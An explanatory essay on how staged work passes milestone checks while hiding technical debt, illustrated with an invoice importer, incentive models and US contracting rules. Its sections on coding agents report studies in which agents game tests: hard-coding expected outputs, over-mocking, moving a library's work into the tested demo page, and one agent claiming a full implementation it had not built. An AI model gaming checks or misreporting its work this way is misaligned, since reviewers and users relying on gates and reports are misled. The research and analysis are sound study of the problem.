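# Work that passes intermediate gates while accumulating hidden technical debt

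## What does it mean for work to pass a gate with hidden debt?

Large projects usually run in stages. A contractor pours the foundations before raising the walls, and a software team writes the code that reads the data before the code that analyses it. At the end of a stage, somebody checks the work and decides whether the next stage may begin, and often whether to pay for the one just finished. A gate is any such check, including a milestone review, a customer's acceptance test or an automated test run. The builder is whoever does the work (a person, a team, a contractor or an AI agent), and the reviewer is whoever relies on the gate to decide whether work may continue.

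Gates exist because late corrections cost more than early ones. Allman (2012), in *Managing Technical Debt*, gives this as the reasoning behind the "waterfall" model of software development, in which a team settles all the requirements, then completes the design, then builds. The cost of a change grows exponentially as the system develops, so the team tries to get each stage right before moving on. Allman thinks the model fails in practice because requirements keep changing and a team almost never understands the whole problem at the start. He would often rather give customers an incomplete prototype early. Teams that work this way still have gates, and a team that releases every two weeks has more of them than a waterfall team.

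However often reviews happen, the gate criterion, which is what the reviewer actually examines, covers less than the milestone is supposed to achieve. One reason is that reviewing everything would take nearly as much time as building it, and at least as much skill. Another is that a milestone is a general claim, and a test can check only a finite number of cases. Some properties, such as how hard the work will be to change next year, also do not show when it runs.

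A bookkeeping firm orders a program to handle its customers' invoices. For the first milestone, the program must read any invoice file a customer sends and store the date, amount and tax. Customers use different layouts, and some bill in foreign currencies or send credit notes. The reviewer runs the program on three sample files and checks the stored figures against the correct ones. If all three match, the builder goes on to the second stage, which calculates the tax each customer owes. The gate criterion covers only those three files, while the milestone covers every file the firm will ever receive, so a builder can meet the criterion and fall well short of the milestone, for instance by leaving the awkward layouts for later.

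### Cunningham's loan

Software engineers call this technical debt. Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison with borrowing in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), which describes how his small team grew a system for managing short-term investments from a working prototype, rewriting its mature sections many times. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he wrote. A little debt speeds development if the team promptly repays it with a rewrite. Otherwise, every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest, and enough debt can bring an engineering organisation to a standstill. Cunningham also noted that immature code may work fine and completely satisfy the customer, so the metaphor has always covered work that a customer had good reason to accept.

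Ward Cunningham meant something narrower by technical debt than most people now do. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, the transcript of a 2009 video, he recalled having to explain to his boss why the team was refactoring, that is, reorganising the program's code to fit what they had learned. The team had come to understand its financial objects better than the program reflected, and the mismatch would slow down all later work. They borrowed by releasing software before they fully understood the problem, and they repaid the loan by putting what they learned back into the program. He said bloggers had confused this with writing code poorly and intending to do a good job later, which he never favoured. He thought code should express the programmer's current understanding as well as possible, even if that understanding is partial, because a team can repay the loan only if the code is clean enough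 to rework.

By then people were already using the term more broadly. McConnell (2007), in *Technical Debt*, counted as debt a junior programmer's bad code, tests that a team put off until after the release, and makeshift code to keep two unreconciled databases in sync. InfoQ's *Dissecting Technical Debt* (2009), a round-up of views among agile developers, quotes a definition by the software writer Martin Fowler that starts from a "quick and dirty" design choice, which is close to the reading Cunningham rejected. Allman's 2012 list included skipped documentation, obscure error messages and systems administrators who go on holiday without having trained a co-worker. Kruchten, Nord and Ozkaya (2012), in *Technical Debt*, complained that the concept had become diluted. They cited talk of test debt, people debt and documentation debt, and wondered whether every function not yet written now counted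 as "requirement debt".

Researchers have since tried to narrow the term again. *Managing Technical Debt in Software Engineering* (Avgeriou, Kruchten and colleagues, 2016) reports a definition agreed on at a week-long seminar of researchers, practitioners and tool vendors. Technical debt consists of design or implementation constructs that are expedient in the short term but can make future changes more costly or impossible. It affects only internal qualities, mainly how easy the system is to maintain and develop further. *Reframing Technical Debt* (Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2025), a manifesto from a later workshop, keeps that definition and strongly cautions against overusing the term.

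On this strict reading, an importer that fails on half the customers' files is unfinished or broken work rather than technical debt. McConnell excludes deferred features because they require no interest payments. Kruchten and colleagues exclude missing features and defects because people outside the development team can see them, whereas debt is mostly visible only to developers. Both arguments are sound as long as everybody knows that the feature is missing. But once the import milestone is recorded as complete, the missing half is on nobody's list, and whoever writes the tax stage will rely on it. It is then as invisible as bad structure and hampers later work in much the same way. It therefore makes sense to group the two together when studying gates, so hidden debt means technical debt or unfinished work that the gate does not show and the builder has not declared.

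### Declared, broken, unintended

Builders often have good reason to postpone work. The programmer writing the importer might put in a stub for credit notes, a placeholder with the form of a component but not its function, so that colleagues can start running the rest. If the stub halts with a message that the program does not yet support credit notes, and the handover note lists the gap, the reviewer can accept the milestone anyway, withhold approval or ask for the missing piece. This is declared debt, and it is ordinary good practice. Allman says that a simple but slow algorithm can be the right choice in a prototype, provided that the schedule allows time to replace it, somebody tracks the issue and the programmer knows that a better algorithm exists. McConnell describes an organisation that enters every debt in its defect tracker with an estimate of the effort needed to clear it, and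 treats anything older than 90 days as critical. He also advises against taking any shortcut too minor to put on the list, because it is too minor to make a difference.

It matters where debt is recorded. Allman notes that almost all systems have "TODO" comments somewhere in the source code. But a reviewer who runs three sample files never opens the source code, so a comment there may help the next programmer without informing the reviewer. Builders also need to be able to speak candidly. The 2025 manifesto by Avgeriou and colleagues lists psychological safety first among its values, meaning that people can talk about debt and how it arose without fear for their careers.

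Code debt is code that works but is harder to change or extend than it need be, which distinguishes it from unfinished or broken behaviour. Suppose the importer reads every layout and stores the right figures, but the programmer wrote a separate copy of the whole routine for each customer. When the tax rules change, someone has to edit forty copies. *Technical Debt* (Fowler, 2019) gives an example in which a feature that should take four days takes six because the code's structure is confusing. The extra two days are the interest. Cleaning up the structure takes five days, so a single feature would take nine days with the cleanup and six without it, but three similar features would take seventeen days with it and eighteen without. The interest arises only when somebody works on that part of the code, which is why Fowler is content to leave terrible code alone if it is stable.

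Code debt slows down the programmers who later change the code, but an importer that misreads files harms its users by producing wrong tax bills, even if nobody edits the code again. A reviewer who treats the two as the same kind of debt will misjudge when the harm occurs and who it affects.

Builders sometimes take on debt knowingly, as a gamble. The CalMail system at the University of California, Berkeley, went down in November 2011 because the university had put off an upgrade even though it knew the system was near capacity. Two disks failed in quick succession during a spike in use. The official responsible told the press that he had chosen not to spend a million dollars on software with twelve months left to run. Allman, who recounts the case, calls this a bad gamble that could have succeeded, and gives the official credit for knowing that he was making it.

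Much debt involves no decision. Fowler points out in *Technical Debt Quadrant* that a team ignorant of good design practices takes on debt without realising how much. Even a careful team may learn how it should have built a system only by building it, which is close to what Cunningham originally meant. Kruchten and colleagues add that a sound choice can turn into debt because the technology around it advances. McConnell mentions companies that buy another firm and only then discover its technical debt. According to Avgeriou and colleagues, the 2016 seminar concluded that debt often arises unintentionally and surprises developers, who mostly notice it during maintenance.

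Hidden debt therefore does not prove dishonesty. A builder who has never seen an invoice in a foreign currency cannot list foreign currencies as missing. Asking for a candid list of shortcuts will reveal only the deliberate ones, at best. Automated code analysis finds only some of the rest, because in the industry cases that the 2016 seminar considered, the most significant debt came from design trade-offs that code quality measurements do not detect.

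### Surfacing and inheriting

Hidden debt surfaces when a later stage finds it. A later stage inherits the debt when its builder works on top of it unaware.

Suppose the importer stores a tax of zero whenever it cannot read the tax line. The builder of the tax stage loads a month of real files, notices that a third of the customers appear to owe nothing, and traces the zeros back to the importer. The debt has surfaced one stage late, but the repair still mostly involves fixing the importer. If the builder instead develops the tax stage against the same three sample files, everything matches, the second gate also passes, and a third stage starts producing annual reports from the totals. Each new stage then depends on the faulty importer, even though nobody has done anything unusual since the first milestone.

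More than one of these terms can apply to the same debt over time. Debt that one stage inherits may surface three stages later, or when the first customer complains, and by then the repair has to cover whatever people have built on it. In their 2016 report, Avgeriou and colleagues call some of this cost accruing interest, the additional cost of developing new software that depends on not-quite-right code. They also list recurring interest, such as slower work and extra defects. Allman writes that debt is almost invisible at first because it hasn't yet caused extra work, so a quick and highly functional first version makes its programmer look good at the expense of the engineers who join later.

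Hidden debt matters to anyone who gives a long task to a coding agent, an AI system that reads, writes and runs code over many steps with little human help. Avgeriou and colleagues warned in 2025 against assuming that tool-generated code or designs carry no debt. A reviewer who looks only at checkpoints sees the gate results and whatever the agent reports, but misses the work in between, when a human colleague might have casually mentioned a shortcut. How much a run of passed gates should reassure that reviewer depends on whether debt tends to surface or be inherited by later work.

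Let *h* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the importer has a serious hidden gap, and *s* the chance that the next stage would expose such a gap. If the next stage reveals no problem, the chance that the gap is there becomes *h*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *hs*). Suppose, for illustration, that *h* is 30 per cent. If later stages expose such gaps four times in five, one clean stage lowers the chance to about 8 per cent, and the reviewer can settle for a quick check of the importer because the tax stage will act as a second one. If they expose gaps one time in ten, one clean stage lowers it only to 28 per cent, and five leave it at about 20. Even that figure assumes that each stage offers a new chance to find the gap, which is not the case if an agent keeps testing against the same three files. When later stages are this unlikely to expose a gap, the reviewer would do better to examine the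 importer thoroughly before the tax stage begins.

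## How can a milestone be met while the hard part is left undone?

The bookkeeping firm's gate for the invoice importer amounts to two lines of code. (The examples here are in slightly simplified Python.)

```python
for name in ["a.csv", "b.csv", "c.csv"]:
    assert read_invoices(name) == correct_figures[name]
```

The run stops with an error at the first mismatch. A builder can get through this loop with an unfinished importer in at least six ways, most of which start from habits that careful programmers also have.

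### Six ways past three sample files

Many builders do the easy cases first.

```python
def read_invoice(row, layout):
    if layout == "standard":
        return read_standard(row)
    return None    # other layouts later
```

If all three samples use the standard layout, the reviewer sees three matches. Starting with that layout makes sense, because the firm gets something to try within days. But the remaining cases may need a different design. A programmer who has only dealt with domestic invoices may have created a record with a date, an amount and a tax figure, but no currency field. Adding foreign invoices then means changing the record and everything that reads it, including any code already written for the tax stage. Counting layouts also overstates progress. If the files of 36 out of 40 customers import correctly, the importer is 90 per cent complete by that count, even if the last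 four customers need as much work as all the others combined.

A builder can also leave a stub in place of a whole component.

```python
def read_credit_note(row):
    return None    # TODO
```

A credit note cancels all or part of an earlier invoice. This stub lets the rest of the program run, but it silently drops every credit note, so a customer appears to owe tax on sales it has since refunded. The reviewer cannot tell this stub from one that halts with a message, because none of the sample files contains a credit note.

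Programmers also put placeholders in tests. A test of foreign invoices needs an exchange rate, and the programmer may use a mock, a stand-in that gives a fixed reply, to avoid relying on an outside service.

```python
get_rate = Mock(return_value=1.0)
```

The mock makes the test quick and repeatable, but with a rate of 1.0, the test passes even if the importer never converts anything. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that coding agents are more likely than other contributors to add mocks, and that the resulting tests may be less effective at checking real interactions. A mock can also be wrong without causing any error. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) examined 660 test suites that ran successfully, written by the language model DeepSeek alone and by three coding agents built on it. Of the errors where the agents' mocks departed from the intended ones, more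 than 44 per cent in both Java and Python were missing checks on the mocks. In one case, an agent's mock always returned "true" when its reply should have depended on the request.

Hard-coding, in its crudest form, dispenses with the importer altogether.

```python
ANSWERS = {"a.csv": figures_a, "b.csv": figures_b, "c.csv": figures_c}

def read_invoices(name):
    return ANSWERS[name]
```

The reviewer again sees three matches. Anyone who opened the code would immediately understand what had happened, but a milder form is harder to recognise.

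```python
if customer == "Hartley Ltd":
    date_format = "month first"
```

Suppose file b comes from Hartley, which writes dates with the month first, and the importer has been reading 3 April as 4 March. These two lines fix the sample, but the importer still cannot detect which date order any other customer uses. A setting for each customer might be a good design if somebody fills it in whenever a customer joins, but here it exists only because one test failed. A builder who repairs failing tests one at a time can accumulate dozens of such lines without deciding to fake anything.

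Feature isolation can occur even when the builder has written every feature.

```python
def read_amount(row):
    if row.is_credit_note:
        return -row.amount
    if row.currency != "GBP":
        return row.amount * get_rate(row.currency)
    return row.amount
```

This function correctly returns −100 for a £100 credit note and, at 85 pence to the euro, 85 for a €100 invoice. But for a €100 credit note it returns −100 instead of −85, because it handles credit notes before it checks the currency. If one sample file contains a credit note in pounds and another contains an invoice in euros, the reviewer sees both features working. The two features need a common design in which the function first converts every amount to pounds and then decides the sign.

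Combinations of features soon outnumber the features themselves. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a gate that tests each feature by itself covers none of them. A builder can leave this gap despite reading the specification, writing each feature in good faith and seeing every test pass. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, describe the same pattern in database programs written by coding agents, and they too regard it as a natural result of working through separate checks rather than a deliberate exploit.

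A builder may also read the gate criterion narrowly and deliver what the reviewer will look at instead of what the milestone was for. For example, the firm may need an importer that the tax program can call, but the reviewer checks it through a demonstration screen.

```python
# demo.py: the reviewer runs this
rows = parse_file(name)       # the reading code lives in the demo
show(rows)

# importer.py: the tax stage will call this
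def read_invoices(name):
    ...                       # unfinished, and the demo never calls it
```

The screen shows the right figures for any file the reviewer cares to load, so even a surprise file would not reveal the problem.

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, observed coding agents meeting a milestone while leaving the hard part undone. They asked two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each running in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, to rebuild an existing data table as a library of reusable components for the web framework Angular. A library shows nothing on screen by itself, so the 222 tests ran on a demonstration page that was meant to use it. In six of the eighteen runs, the agents had no access to the tests and delivered real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other twelve, the agents could run the tests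 and see the names of those that failed, but not the test code. Eleven of these runs scored 221 or 222.

In seven of those eleven, however, the demonstration page did some of the library's work itself. The researchers examined four functions, such as sorting and selecting rows, and in each of these seven runs the library's own version of at least one was unused or missing. To confirm this, they disabled the column-resizing code in one such library, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they did the same in a run where the page used the library, 12 of the 29 failed. One agent wrote a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, then announced that it had implemented the component, with sorting, selection and resizing, and reported 222 passes. Three runs for each model and condition are too few to estimate how common this is, but they do show that an agent can get a near-perfect score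 without producing the main deliverable.

Finally, work can pass with conditions that nobody follows up. The reviewer knows that foreign currencies are missing but accepts the milestone because the tax team is waiting, on the condition that the builder adds them later. The builder marks the relevant test accordingly.

```python
@skip("foreign currency: finish before stage 2")
def test_foreign_invoice():
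    ...
```

The automated report now shows "3 passed, 1 skipped", which normally counts as a pass. This debt stays declared only as long as someone keeps the list. If another reviewer takes over at the second gate and sees only that the import milestone is complete, the gap is as hidden as if the builder had never mentioned it.

### How much can a partial check catch?

A reviewer might hope to catch most of these gaps by testing more cases. Suppose that the milestone promises a long list of behaviours, such as converting euros or reading American dates, and that a share *d* of them is missing. The reviewer picks *k* behaviours at random and tests each one. Each test has a chance of 1 − *d* of landing on something that works, so the chance that the work passes all of them is about

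(1 − *d*)^*k*

If a tenth of the behaviours are missing, the importer has a 73 per cent chance of passing three such tests, about a 12 per cent chance of passing 20, and about a 1 per cent chance of passing 44. If only one behaviour in a hundred is missing, the reviewer needs 459 tests to bring the chance of a pass below 1 per cent.

These figures assume that the builder does not know which behaviours the reviewer will pick. A builder who knows all *k* cases can make those work and pass every time, whatever *d* is, so 44 visible tests may give less assurance than three surprise ones. If the work fails and the reviewer explains which cases went wrong, the builder can fix only those, and running the same tests again gives little new information. Drawing a fresh sample for each attempt avoids that problem, but repeated attempts raise the chance of passing by luck. A builder who submits the same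 unchanged importer five times, against 20 new tests each time, has a 48 per cent chance of passing at least once.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 20 tests are really four situations with five near-identical examples of each, the reviewer has in effect run four tests, and the importer passes 66 per cent of the time. Picking from a finite list without repeats helps the reviewer slightly. If ten of 100 behaviours are missing and the reviewer tests 20 different ones, the chance of a pass is 9.5 per cent instead of 12 per cent. Each test must also detect the fault it lands on, and a test with a badly chosen mock may miss it.

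Invoices chosen at random from last month's post may not include the hard cases, which are often rare. If the missing tenth of the behaviours affects only 2 per cent of invoices, the importer will pass a test of 44 random invoices 41 per cent of the time. A builder who does the common cases first benefits from this without trying to. The reviewer would do better to list the kinds of invoice and draw from the list, but this requires knowing what the hard kinds are. If the list has an entry for credit notes and an entry for foreign currency but none for foreign credit notes, sampling from it will not expose feature isolation. Similarly, loading more files into a demonstration screen will not show that the tax program has nothing to call.

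### What happens when pay depends on the gate?

The sampling formula takes the gaps as given. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) helps explain why they tend to be where nobody measures. In its economic model, an employer hires a worker for a job with several parts, some easier to measure than others. The worker decides how much attention to give each part, and pay can rise in proportion to measured performance. Extra effort on one part makes effort on the others more burdensome. Up to a certain number of hours, however, the worker is content to work for a fixed wage and to divide his time as the employer asks.

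Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a contractor remodelling a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and without some attention to detail the job is worth nothing. Under these assumptions, the best contract pays a fixed sum, with no bonus for punctuality. For a fixed sum, the contractor works the hours he is content to work and splits them as the homeowner wishes, so she gets some speed and some care. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on care, so he moves all his attention to speed and the job is worthless. This holds even if the contractor does not mind risk.

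For the importer, matching the three sample files is like finishing on time, and handling everyone else's files is like attention to detail. Paying the builder for the three matches shifts effort to those files from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave her pupils the answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own performance rating, much as a builder might hard-code the importer's output for the sample files.

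Payment can still sensibly depend on a gate in some cases. Contracts for commercial buildings commonly reward timely completion, whereas contracts for home remodelling seldom do. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to commercial work being more standardised, which makes it easier for the buyer to specify and monitor quality. If they are right, the firm can safely offer a larger reward for passing the gate once it has a decent way to check the other files. They also show that an employer can gain by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure ones to another, with strong incentives only for the first. But they acknowledge that some tasks cannot be separated, such as producing quickly and producing well. Matching the sample files and reading invoices properly also seem hard to separate.

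The remodelling result is extreme because an hour spent on one part of the job is a perfect substitute for an hour spent on the other. Their more general formula shows what happens otherwise. If only one of two activities is measurable, the best bonus for it depends on

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured activity. *C*₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one raises the worker's cost of extra effort on the other, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured activity becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it. (The full formula divides this by a term for the worker's dislike of risk.) When the activities compete, *C*₁₂ is positive and the bonus should shrink. When work on one makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and the bonus should grow.

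A general importer will also pass a test on three sample files. If writing it takes barely more work than handling those three files as special cases, rewarding a pass on the samples does little harm. The incentive to take shortcuts is strongest when special cases are easy to write and the general method takes much more work, as it does in the hard part of a project.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model assumes pay that rises steadily with performance, but a builder typically gets a lump sum for passing a gate and nothing more for doing better. This difference makes gates look worse, because once the third file matches, the builder has no financial reason to continue.

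### Can tighter deadlines reduce shortcuts?

Money is only one motive. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001), by Robert Austin of Harvard Business School, models developers who care about quality but fear what a missed deadline will do to their careers. A press release from INFORMS, an operations research society, recounts a case he cites, in *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001). Developers were running late with the software for a new manufacturing plant and took a shortcut they knew would eventually crash the system, when their part in it would be less obvious. They met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

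*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) sets out Austin's model in full. Two developers work for the same manager. Each has a probability *p* of getting a deadline that she cannot meet with good work, and neither knows whether the other's deadline is realistic. A developer with an impossible deadline either reports a delay or takes a shortcut, which the manager cannot detect. If she reports a delay and her colleague delivers on time, she looks bad and loses *C*. Shortcuts damage the company's reputation, so each developer loses *Q*₁ if one of them takes a shortcut and *Q*₂ if both do. Austin assumes that *C* > *Q*₂ > *Q*₁ > 0, which makes looking bad the largest loss.

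Suppose the colleague always reports delays honestly. A developer with an impossible deadline then looks bad only if her colleague's deadline was realistic, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. Reporting the delay therefore costs her (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and a shortcut costs her *Q*₁. Honesty is at least as good for her when

*p* ≥ 1 − *Q*₁/*C*

With *C* = 4 and *Q*₁ = 2, the threshold is 0.5. If 40 per cent of deadlines are impossible, she would lose 2.4 by being honest and 2 by taking a shortcut, so she takes the shortcut. If 90 per cent are impossible, she would lose only 0.4 by being honest, because her colleague is probably late too.

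Austin advises setting deadlines so aggressively that most people miss them, which removes the stigma of being late and therefore the reason for shortcuts. Managers who worry about shortcuts usually add slack instead. In the model, slack makes impossible deadlines rarer, but below the threshold each one that remains still produces a shortcut. Austin recommends keeping two sets of dates, generous estimates for planning and tighter deadlines for motivating developers, perhaps presented as stretch goals that few people regularly meet.

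The result depends on the developers trusting each other. If her colleague always takes shortcuts, an honest developer looks bad whenever her deadline is impossible. With *p* at 0.9 and *Q*₂ at 3, her average loss is then 5.8 if she stays honest and 2.9 if she takes shortcuts too. Above the threshold, therefore, mutual honesty and mutual shortcuts are both stable, and Austin's prediction assumes that the pair will settle on honesty because it is better for both.

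Basten and colleagues tested the model's prediction that reporting jumps from none to all at *p* = 0.5. They used the same penalties with German software students, who were paid according to their results. In the first experiment, 48 students chose between abstract options over 48 rounds. When the deadline was impossible, they reported the delay 25 per cent of the time at a *p* of 0.4, 58 per cent at 0.6, 56 per cent at 0.75 and 79 per cent at 0.9. In the second experiment, 124 students did small web-page tasks over 11 rounds, and honest reports rose from 43 per cent at 0.4 to 60 per cent at 0.9.

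Basten and colleagues take this as support for Austin, with a higher threshold than he predicted. But every shortcut stays in the project, and tighter deadlines also create more occasions to take one. In the second experiment, the 32 students at 0.4 took 92 shortcuts, and the 32 at 0.9 took 127. In the first experiment, the total rose from 172 at 0.4 to 189 at 0.75 and fell clearly only at 0.9, to 110. A manager who wants less hidden debt would have to make nearly every deadline impossible, which Basten and colleagues concede may be unworkable. They also think the model suits traditional projects better than agile teams, whose members talk daily and would soon discover the policy.

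Derek Jones, who writes the software engineering blog *The Shape of Code*, thinks the analysis has no practical use because nobody can put reasonable values on the penalties. That is a fair objection to using the formula to set deadlines, but the direction of the effects may still be useful. The threshold falls if the penalty for looking bad is smaller, and disappears once *C* is no greater than *Q*₁. A manager who responds calmly to honest delays might therefore achieve what Austin wanted without the impossible deadlines. Jones warns that developers might then always ask for more time, and he suggests regular code reviews, which make it more likely that someone will notice a lone shortcut.

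Adding more gates could also make things worse. *Under Pressure* (Van Oorschot, Sengupta and van Wassenhove, 2018), as summarised by BI Norwegian Business School, argues that a team with too many intermediate deadlines has no time to recover from one before the next arrives. As schedule pressure grows, the team has less attention for finding errors and is more tempted to take shortcuts. The paper found that stages of two to three months worked best. Austin argues that pressure removes the stigma of lateness, whereas *Under Pressure* argues that it mainly reduces the time for careful work. Both effects could occur in the same team.

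### Which parts apply to coding agents?

Developers may train a coding agent by rewarding it when its code passes tests. This makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever passed, whether it was a general method or a special case. Although the agent earns no wage and has no career to protect, training can therefore lead it to favour the measured part of the job, like the contractor in the economic model.

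*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to this case. It treats the agent as if it were dividing limited effort among several qualities of the work, only some of which the evaluation covers. The parameter λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the user's actual aims, drives the agent's behaviour. If the user values a quality at *w* and the evaluation rewards it at *r*, that quality has a weight of λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* in the agent's choices. An unmeasured quality has a weight of only (1 − λ)*w*.

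For example, if a measured and an unmeasured quality each have a value of 1, the measured one has a reward of 1, and λ = 0.5, their weights are 1 and 0.5 respectively. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80 per cent of its effort into the measured quality and 20 per cent into the other, although the user would want an even split.

Wang and Huang conclude that any optimised agent will neglect what its evaluation does not cover, however developers train it. This follows almost directly from their assumption about how agents weigh things, and they offer no measurements of real agents to support it. They argue that an agent need only behave as if it weighed things this way, and they propose a test for that. Even if they are right, a small share of a large budget may be plenty. If an agent's budget grows tenfold and it still gives 20 per cent to the unmeasured quality,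 it spends twice the whole original budget on that quality.

Their argument about agents with many tools is more useful for thinking about gates. They assume that every tool adds at least one quality to check and that many pairs of tools add another, so the number of qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers shrinks towards zero. The same reasoning applies to the features of a program. It suggests that feature isolation will get harder to catch as projects grow, unless a common design limits how features can interact.

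An agent can also favour the tests because of how someone directs it, without further training. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, one set of instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". With these instructions, the Claude agent kept its library in use in all three runs. The GPT agent ran the tests in two of its three runs, and both times it moved sorting, selection and resizing into the demonstration page. In the third, it never ran the tests and built a genuine library that scored 161. A single run proves little, but the contrast suggests that running the tests narrowed what the agent built, even though nobody had told it to treat them as the goal.

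Austin's advice about deadlines does not apply to agents, because it relies on colleagues who no longer mind being late. But agents can face a similar choice between reporting a delay and taking a shortcut. If an operator sets an agent to keep working until every test passes, the agent fails if it honestly reports that credit notes are unfinished and succeeds if it hard-codes the expected figures. The operator can change that by accepting a list of unfinished items as a legitimate way to end the task. As with human builders, though, the list would leave out any gap the agent had not noticed.

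## What have contracts learned about accepting unfinished work?

People bought half-built ships and houses long before they bought software, and their contracts address many of the gaps described above. The payment terms specify what a builder must show before being paid, and the acceptance terms specify who pays for faults found after acceptance.

### How can a builder game milestone payments?

A builder on a long job must pay for wages and materials months before having anything to deliver. Under milestone payment, the buyer covers some of these costs by paying part of the price at each gate. This also gives the buyer a reason to look at the work early, but a builder who knows the schedule can exploit it.

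The simplest way is to charge more of the price in the early stages. Suppose the bookkeeping firm pays £100,000 for its invoice program, which is built in four stages at a total cost to the builder of £80,000.

| Stage | Builder's cost | Front-loaded payment | Payment in proportion to cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice importer | £10,000 | £40,000 | £12,500 |
| Tax calculation | £20,000 | £25,000 | £25,000 |
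| Annual reports | £25,000 | £20,000 | £31,250 |
| Link to the firm's accounts | £25,000 | £15,000 | £31,250 |

With the front-loaded schedule, the builder is £30,000 ahead after the first gate, but finishing the job would then cost £70,000 and bring in only £60,000, so a builder who thought only about money would walk away. If payments were proportional to cost, finishing would bring in £17,500 more than it cost.

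Hidden debt can turn a fair payment schedule into a front-loaded one. Suppose the builder leaves the awkward layouts out of the importer and spends £4,000 on it instead of £10,000. If adding them later costs £18,000, because the tax stage now depends on the wrong design, the remaining work costs £88,000 and the remaining payments come to £87,500. The firm has unknowingly paid for more work than it has received.

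A payment schedule can also reward activity. Milestones such as "design review held" and "development team in place" are easy to confirm, but a builder can reach both without solving anything difficult. Or the buyer may pay for parts that are present but do not work, such as a pump that isn't connected to power or an importer that the tax program cannot call. Both would pass a check against a list of deliverables.

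### What do US federal rules require of a payment event?

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government purchasing, counters each of these tricks. Part 32 of the *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the rules that began in 2025, covers performance-based payments. These are the preferred way to finance a contractor before delivery if the government's contracting officer finds them practical and the contractor agrees.

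Each event that triggers a payment must be an integral and necessary part of the work, and the contract must describe what counts as success. Signing a contract, exercising an option or letting time pass does not qualify. The event need not be critical to the project, but the government must be able to verify it easily.

That last condition rules out vague claims of progress, but it also encourages officials to choose events that are easy to check, which affects a builder's effort in the way Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. A description of success such as "the importer matches the correct figures on three sample files" would meet the condition and still allow every shortcut in the previous section.

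To prevent front-loading, each payment must be proportionate to the value of the event. The contracting officer must also make sure that the payments do not leave the contractor with an unreasonably low or negative investment in the job, and may ask for a forecast of the contractor's spending if other information is not enough. Total payments cannot exceed 90 per cent of the price.

Officials use judgement to set the value of an event. They may base it on engineering estimates of the hours the event will take, which a contractor usually knows more about than the government does. A 2007 notice in the Federal Register records a worry that officials would inflate the value of events to avoid paperwork. The regulators replied that the existing requirement to match payment to value was sufficient. That requirement limits deliberate front-loading, but an official who mistakenly believes the importer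 is complete will still overvalue it.

Where one event depends on another, the contract must identify the dependency, and the government may not pay for the later event until the contractor has successfully completed the earlier one. Under this rule, the builder of the invoice program could not collect payment for the tax calculation while the importer was still failing its gate. The rule prevents a builder from skipping a hard stage, but it does little about an importer that has already passed its gate with three files, because the contract counts that event as complete. The firm would gain more by making payment for the tax calculation depend on correct results for a fresh month of invoices, which the builder could not produce without a working importer.

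These payments are advances that the government deducts from what it owes on delivery. It can recover them in full if the contractor defaults, although a contractor that has already spent the money may be unable to repay it. Paying for an event therefore does not mean accepting the work. Many software gates combine the two decisions, so a passed test run both releases the money and counts as accepting the work as finished.

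### When is acceptance final?

The government accepts goods when an authorised official takes ownership of them on its behalf. Until then, it can reject goods that do not conform to the contract, and its own inspections do not relieve the contractor of responsibility for defects. After acceptance, its position is much weaker. Under the standard clause for fixed-price goods, *Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996), acceptance is "conclusive, except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud", or as the contract otherwise provides.

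A latent defect is one that exists at acceptance but that a reasonable inspection could not have found. Any other defect present at acceptance is a patent defect. Gross mistakes amounting to fraud are, roughly, serious misstatements that the government relied on, even if nobody meant to deceive it.

The distinction would hurt the bookkeeping firm if the importer failed on every invoice in euros. The builder could argue that the firm knew it had foreign customers and would have found the problem by trying one of their files. The defect would then probably be patent, and the firm would have to live with it. A fault that appears only when a credit note in euros arrives on the last day of the tax year is more likely to count as latent. If the builder had typed in the answers for the three samples and presented the result as a general importer, the firm could allege fraud. So the clause protects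 a buyer against fraud and against defects that a sensible gate would miss, but gives little help to a buyer who hardly checked the work.

A builder's disclosure can also work against the buyer. If the builder says that the importer doesn't handle foreign currencies and the firm accepts it anyway, the firm can hardly claim later that it couldn't have discovered the gap. It has to write the missing work into the terms of acceptance.

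The recent rewrite of the regulations has not changed this clause. The Department of Energy (2025) text for the rewritten rules has the same wording, still dated August 1996. Under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*, military contracting officers have used the rewritten quality rules since 1 February 2026. For most agencies, the rewritten rules are interim. Eight of the twelve formal proposals had been issued by 18 September 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports a plan to move all clauses to a new subpart, which may give this one a new number.

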